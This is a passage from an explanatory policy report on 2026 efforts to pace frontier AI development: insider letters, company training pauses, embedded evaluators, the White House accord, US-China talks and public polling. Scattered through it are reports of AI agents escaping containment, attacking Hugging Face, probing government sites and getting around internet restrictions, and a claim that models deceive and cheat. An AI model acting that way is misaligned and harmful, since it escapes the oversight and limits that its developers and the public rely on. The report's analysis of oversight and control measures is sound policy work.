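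The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

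The number in that headline had risen to 1,224 a day later and 1,324 by the start of August. Amodei and Kaplan signed, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and employees of Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with the White House the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

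This request was much milder than the one in the 2023 letter. As Nolan (2026) summarizes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the employees asked a government for the means to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". They did not propose a threshold or a date, and their employers could endorse the letter without changing any training runs. Still, the request addressed the main practical failure of 2023, which was that nobody could verify a pause.

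### Amodei's three steps

Some insiders thought the danger was already too great for that. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later.

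Amodei said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents might do. Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about the dangers by studying them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these dangers directly. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

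He also warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the model's usual safeguards for the test. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because developers need to test what a model can do without safeguards, and the barrier that failed was meant to isolate such a test from the outside world.

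The first of Amodei's three steps is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Holland & Knight suggest that once a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, for example, such an agreement might require its developer to obtain specified safety certifications before continuing. The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. In his second essay, Amodei says this means working with China while keeping American export controls.

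Altman promised that OpenAI would accept similar outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment on his company's behalf. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Two other executives did not join them. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that a company should not release a product if it is not confident that the product is safe, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, but Huang's rule is how most industries work. The rule would not have prevented the Hugging Face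 attack, though, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Amodei's second step may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal whatever their benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a judge could regard a joint promise to slow development as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal. In a 1978 case the firm cites, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence that price competition would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work.

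If a court saw the agreement as part of a legitimate joint project, it would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies could improve their chances by investing together in safety research while each set its own timetable, but then they would not have agreed on a pace. Amodei therefore wants government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. Felstead (2026) had raised the same problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic's statement in June.

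Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Their concern is reasonable, since rivals who meet to discuss slowing down could also discuss prices. A law that limited every company's pace would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other. Embedded evaluators also raise few antitrust problems, since each company can admit them separately.

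### What the companies stopped

Between July and September the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, halted some of their work. The main sources are the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), along with reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. GPT-6 Astra was then OpenAI's next flagship model.

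| Company and date of announcement or report | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Until the work met them |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
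| Anthropic, 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely |

These measures took effect faster than any law described so far, apart from the American export order of June. OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, whereas the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the escapes by early December. Developers can act sooner because they know their own systems and don't need to prove anything to a judge before switching one off.

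The early pauses were short, however. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point on its capabilities index, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. The pauses also followed failures or signs of danger, and left open how fast the companies should go once they resumed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was compatible with his statement that progress would "still seem fast", but it shows how little anyone could infer from the word "pacing" in September. Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October scheduled a policy on the pace of development for 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

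For every pause in the table, the public had only the company's word that work had stopped. METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, covered what the agents had done but did not confirm that OpenAI had stopped training. The reason for the September pause was also unclear. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, linked it to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

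Rivals could not verify the pauses either. Even so, the pauses weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped work while its competitors were free to continue, perhaps because it feared another escape more than losing a few weeks. Anthropic also acted without a binding agreement when it delayed training its newest model in November (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Companies can apparently tolerate a short delay, but nobody has yet tested whether one would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

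### The evaluators arrive

Evaluators embedded in the companies could supply some of the missing confirmation. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

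Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

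In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks, which Amodei uses as his model, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six people could presumably notice whether a large training run had stopped, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. But they can confirm a slowdown only if the company has decided on one, and CNA described the evaluators as a safeguard that companies were promoting as a way to avoid slowing down.

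The companies also choose who evaluates them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also act as an embedded evaluator, has a more direct interest. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying it $1 billion over five years, while ITPro reports that both firms expect to invest at least that much in expanding such work. Either way, Accenture has a valuable relationship to protect. An evaluator chosen by a government and paid from a levy on all developers would have less reason to be lenient.

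### Do the leaders gain from restraint?

Amodei made his appeal while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. A leading company would benefit from a rule that preserved the companies' current order.

*Il Foglio* describes the strategy as "raising rivals' costs". A company accepts a burden it can afford, then asks the state to impose it on competitors who can afford it less. The newspaper borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. It says Anthropic plays both parts. *The American Conservative* adds that heavy rules would crush start-ups. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state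 newspaper, made the same accusation about countries, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

Anthropic has a good answer to concerns about start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the federal rules Anthropic proposed in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could block those developers' models, including Anthropic's own. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He admits to a tension in its strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field.

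These replies do not fully answer Karpf's objection. Rules that exempt small companies could still protect the leaders from the few rivals large enough to overtake them. Amodei himself lists among the benefits of coordinated pacing that developers would not sacrifice their "commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for the leaders to accept, but critics suspect that protecting this advantage is what the leaders want. Still, a rule can protect both the public and the company that proposed it. The suspicion is a stronger argument against letting the companies write the limits and choose the inspectors than against having limits at all.

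## The United Nations, the White House accord and the US-China talks, September to November 2026

Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own, but Amodei's other two steps, agreements between companies and between governments, needed help from politicians. World leaders met at the United Nations ten days after he published his essay. By the end of November the Trump administration had signed an accord with six companies and agreed with China to hold talks on AI. The resulting promises covered safety checks and warnings but did not limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

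### A week of speeches in New York

On Monday 21 September the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. On Tuesday António Guterres, the Secretary-General, used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing". Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This summary comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, who had some interest in describing the week's events as a groundswell.

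Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. That would rule out a treaty like MIRI's and probably a much weaker one too. But he was about to agree to AI talks with Xi Jinping, so he seems to object mainly to bodies in which many other countries have a say, and less to deals he makes himself.

China's vice-president, Han Zheng, told the UN that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The statement is too general to dispute and does not commit China to anything.

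On Wednesday 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. According to Aguirre's summary, they did not ask the Council to slow AI development, although Amodei had asked for slower progress eleven days earlier.

The Security Council could in principle require every country to license large training runs, because its decisions can bind all member states. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required them to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and China, the two countries with the most to give up, can each veto such a resolution.

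### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto, can only make recommendations on such matters. In August 2025 it created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which both deal only with non-military AI.

The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they write a report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can warn that safeguards are failing, as they did in September, but they can't demand a company's unpublished test results or order it to stop a training run. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against.

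The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare their approaches. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and its second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Governments take on no duties by attending.

These bodies could still play a part in a future limit on the pace of AI development. Somebody would have to judge whether scientists had reached the consensus that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, and an international panel would be an obvious choice. It would need a new mandate, though, and probably access to unreleased models.

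Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted governments to act at once. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also asked countries to halt recursive self-improvement and to make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for serious harm.

Much of this needs no vote at the UN. Finland could not stop a training run in Texas, but it could ban sales of the resulting model in Finland. A threat to ban sales would be serious only if many countries made it together. The EU already has the power to make that threat, but had not done so by early December. Halting recursive self-improvement would be harder, because it happens inside companies in a few countries, and other governments would have no company to inspect.

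Several heads of state then issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". On 28 September Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded that companies must come under pressure to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

### The White House accord

Trump responded to worries about safety the next day by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, are not on the list.

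The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". These must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
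2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices.

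The first layer covers a gap in European law by applying while a model is still in training. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. The clause on hacking is plainly a response to the summer's escapes, and a company that kept this promise might have prevented them.

The third layer is weaker than it looks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so an auditor could approve lax controls that worked as designed. In the text as quoted, companies do not promise to publish the auditor's findings or to give the auditor the kind of continuing access that Anthropic gives METR.

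They also do not promise to wait for anything, so a company could find a problem, report it to the board committee and go on training while its engineers worked on a repair. Amodei wanted an agreement on limits to the rate of progress, and the closest provision is for regular meetings to set standards. If the companies used those meetings to agree on a slower pace, they would still face the antitrust problem, because a president's signature does not exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.

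Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the signatories wrote that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

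Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a change of direction since June, when Trump ordered a voluntary system for government officials to examine frontier models before release. In September he endorsed what he called "self-policing". The companies had less to fear from this because they can choose their auditors, but they also accepted an outside check on how they handle models still in training.

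### Could a regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, which is illegal under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has often used the act against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

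The commission might be able to use the accord in the same way, since all six companies made their commitments publicly. But a first case usually ends in an order rather than a fine, and eight years passed between Facebook's settlement and its penalty. The commission would also have to show that a company misled consumers in a way that mattered to them. A vague promise of "robust" controls is harder to break than a specific promise about personal data.

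The commission was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the probe had been under way for weeks, so it began before the accord and was not a means of enforcing it. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, so it could learn a good deal about how they handled the summer's incidents. But it has no authority to set the pace of AI development at companies that operate safely, and Trump's 2025 action plan had told it to check whether its earlier cases were burdening AI development.

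On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. He chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head it. The group will consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It could recommend binding limits, but its stated purpose makes that unlikely.

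One of Trump's executive orders of 29 September may have more legal effect than it seems. It requires officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days, by 28 November. A definition broad enough to include spam filters would not help regulate frontier models. But if officials tied it to capability or training compute, Congress could use it as the threshold in a law that slows development, whether or not Trump wanted such a law.

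### Two versions of the same agreement

Trump had hosted Xi in Washington a few days before signing the accord. The two presidents had agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials met in New York before the September summit to discuss sharing information about risks and giving each other early warning.

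Each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, which appeared late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), dated 26 September.

| | United States, 25 September | China, 26 September |
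|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning system | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
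| Limits on development | None | None |

The two lists match except that the US list says "superintelligence" where China's says "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, but this is not an agreement to use it. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general. It would cause trouble if a later agreement restricted "superintelligence" and each side had a different technology in mind.

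Neither government expected the talks to slow its developers. "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," Trump told reporters the day after the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

A lead of that size is an argument for slowing down. If Trump is right, American companies could stop for three months and still be nine months ahead. Anthropic's policy treats a significant lead over competitors as the condition for a pause. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, and he did not estimate how much of it the country could give up for safety.

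China's position on a slowdown is harder to establish, because officials have mostly talked about keeping AI safe. The ministry's eight points include nothing for or against a slower pace. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the Chinese leadership and state-backed media had earlier dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each government thus suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other, and they cannot both be right. If they really believed this, both should be interested in a limit that bound them equally.

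The tone had softened by the time of the summit. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Misuse is a safer subject for diplomats than speed because neither side has to give up any progress to prevent it.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the talks' purpose. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also mentioned a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not offer to slow American development and, in the reported remarks, did not ask China to slow its own.

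This was the American agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement mentions neither testing before release nor human authority over decisions. China does require companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, so its officials would have tests of their own to compare. But those tests largely cover political content, and American officials care more about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

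On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Earlier controls had mostly not covered such access. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The new rules were the closest Washington came that autumn to an enforceable limit on the pace of AI development, but they applied only to China.

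Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The *Global Times* reported that Xi wanted better coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, described an agreement on "minimum guardrails" that did not define superintelligence. Neither government published a list of the guardrails.

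In November Trump sounded more open to rules than he had in September, saying, "I don't mind guardrails." Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A serious limit on frontier training would probably destroy that much, because investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that their models will keep improving. Rules on testing or reporting would cost far less, so they could meet that condition.

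### A promise about war that nobody wrote down

Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA found that no written statement after the talks included this. Xi's public remark about human control did not mention the military.

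Bessent's wording covers two rules. Requiring a human in any military decision would stop a drone from choosing a target by itself, but requiring one only in major actions would let a commander order an attack and leave thousands of smaller choices to machines. He ended the interview with the narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Both countries could probably accept that version without changing their plans, including the new command for autonomous warfare that the Pentagon had announced on 30 September.

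President Biden and Xi set a precedent for such a promise in Lima in 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before Shenzhen, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new promise extends the principle to conventional war. But the human in control could be an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Neither side could check the other's compliance, because that would require watching how the other's officers make decisions in a war.

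The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the laboratories. Bessent told his interviewer that it had "nothing to do with competition". He thought the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He also wrongly claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

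### Who picks up the phone

The incident channel is supposed to prevent a misunderstanding in cases like that one. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see a cyberattack from the United States. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Washington could then convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. He considers a hotline "a step in the right direction".

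Neither government has defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to the news agency AFP, asked whether it would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a warning. A government that received a warning might want to inspect the model, get a copy of its records or have the company shut it down, but the other government has not promised any of these.

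The channel's speed also depends on how quickly companies identify and report incidents. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and during that time an American official with a direct line to Beijing could not have reported anything. No federal law requires companies to report such incidents to Washington quickly.

Staffing also affects whether talks and hotlines last. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who had staffed it. The two militaries have had phone lines for years, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined the Pentagon's call. A line run by permanent technical offices on both sides would be more likely to stay in use through the next quarrel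 or election.

### Whether talks lead to limits

Supporters of the talks do not claim that the talks restrain anyone yet. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of risks that experts can treat as technical problems. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow, but only after the two governments have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Xiao, who works at a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that practical cooperation on safety should continue alongside competition.

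The Cold War offers them some support. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. But they did not agree on the first limits on long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads grew roughly tenfold between the hotline and the mid-1980s. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research, which does not leave room for nine years of building trust.

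Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Bessent said "We must stay ahead" in the AI race in the same interview in which he described the military understanding. For someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, talks that are unlikely to produce a treaty may be worse than no talks, because leaders can cite them when voters ask what they are doing about the danger.

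The fear that talks replace limits seems exaggerated for the US-China dialogue, since there was no limit to replace. Trump had rejected international rules before the dialogue began, and he would probably not have accepted a treaty if Xi had refused to talk. The fear is more justified for the White House accord, because Congress can pass a law without Xi's consent, and companies that already have auditors and board committees can tell lawmakers that a law is unnecessary.

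The talks would do most to slow development if they let each side see more of what the other is building. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint is more likely to last when rivals learn quickly about each other's new capabilities. Sharing methods for testing AI models helps a little with this, and sharing the results would help more. Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI to China, so for now the two sides are likely to share only methods.

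The two presidents planned to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. They could agree there on a written list of reportable incidents and name an office on each side to receive the warnings, and neither country would have to slow its AI development to do so.

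## Voters and local governments, 2025 to November 2026

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few had any way to act on that opinion until November 2026. That month, dozens of towns voted on data centres and the country elected a new Congress.

### What people say about speed

Some pollsters simply asked whether AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center did so in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and AP-NORC, a polling centre run jointly by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran a similar survey in September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Others made people choose between two priorities. Harris contrasted speed with getting AI right (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025), and Fox News contrasted caution with staying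 ahead of China (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll on several policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered slowing down and competing with China separately.

| Pollster | People and dates | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
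| Axios Harris | US public, published May 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Support or oppose each of several policies | Nearly three-quarters for slow, heavily regulated development; just under two-thirds for an immediate pause until safety is proven |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12 to 15 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
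| Pew | US adults, 17 to 23 February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 2,051 US adults, 16 to 18 September 2026 | Separate questions on slowing, stopping and competing | Slow down, but do not stop; develop AI faster than China |

The Pew and AP-NORC results look almost identical, but Pew let people say they were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was undecided. The polls worded their questions differently, so it is hard to tell whether the escapes of AI agents in the summer changed many people's views, but there is no sign of a large shift.

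Fox News made the case for speed as attractive as it could by mentioning China, but only a fifth of voters chose speed. However, the alternative was a "careful approach", which few people would reject, and a careful developer is not necessarily a slow one. In the CBS News survey, people wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States could give up part of it and stay ahead. The public's position is therefore close to mutual pacing in the race game, and gives little support to slowing down alone.

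In AP-NORC's survey, about 8 in 10 people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. Just under half said it about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People are more willing to stop AI development when asked about safety. Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" to respondents, along with its supposed benefits and risks, and then asked how companies should develop it. Thirty percent said companies should never develop it, and another 34% said they should do so only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The total is probably the 64% that the institute cited in support of its *Statement on Superintelligence*. But respondents could support several policies at once, and regulating AI as governments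 regulate medicines or other software was also popular, so someone who supports a pause in such a survey may like a milder policy just as much.

Americans worry more about AI taking jobs than about it causing human extinction. In an October 2026 survey by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reported that voters leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry when a pollster asked them to choose between that and losing control of AI. A truck driver from Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on his motorway.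 His employer might buy such trucks even if nobody trained another frontier model, so slower adoption would help him more than slower development.

Public opinion outside the United States is less clear, because international pollsters have mostly asked about general feelings about AI. In early 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. American opinion is therefore a poor guide to public support for a worldwide slowdown.

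A preference for slower AI is also a weak predictor of how someone votes for Congress. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that in polls before the election, voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote. About 4 in 10 people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. On election day, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But people often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, and NBC's question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters might have been thinking of their electricity bills.

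### Was it really 46 communities out of 47?

Although towns cannot regulate training runs, they can often refuse permission for the data centres where those runs would take place. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to pause or limit building data centres, the Hindustan Times reported.

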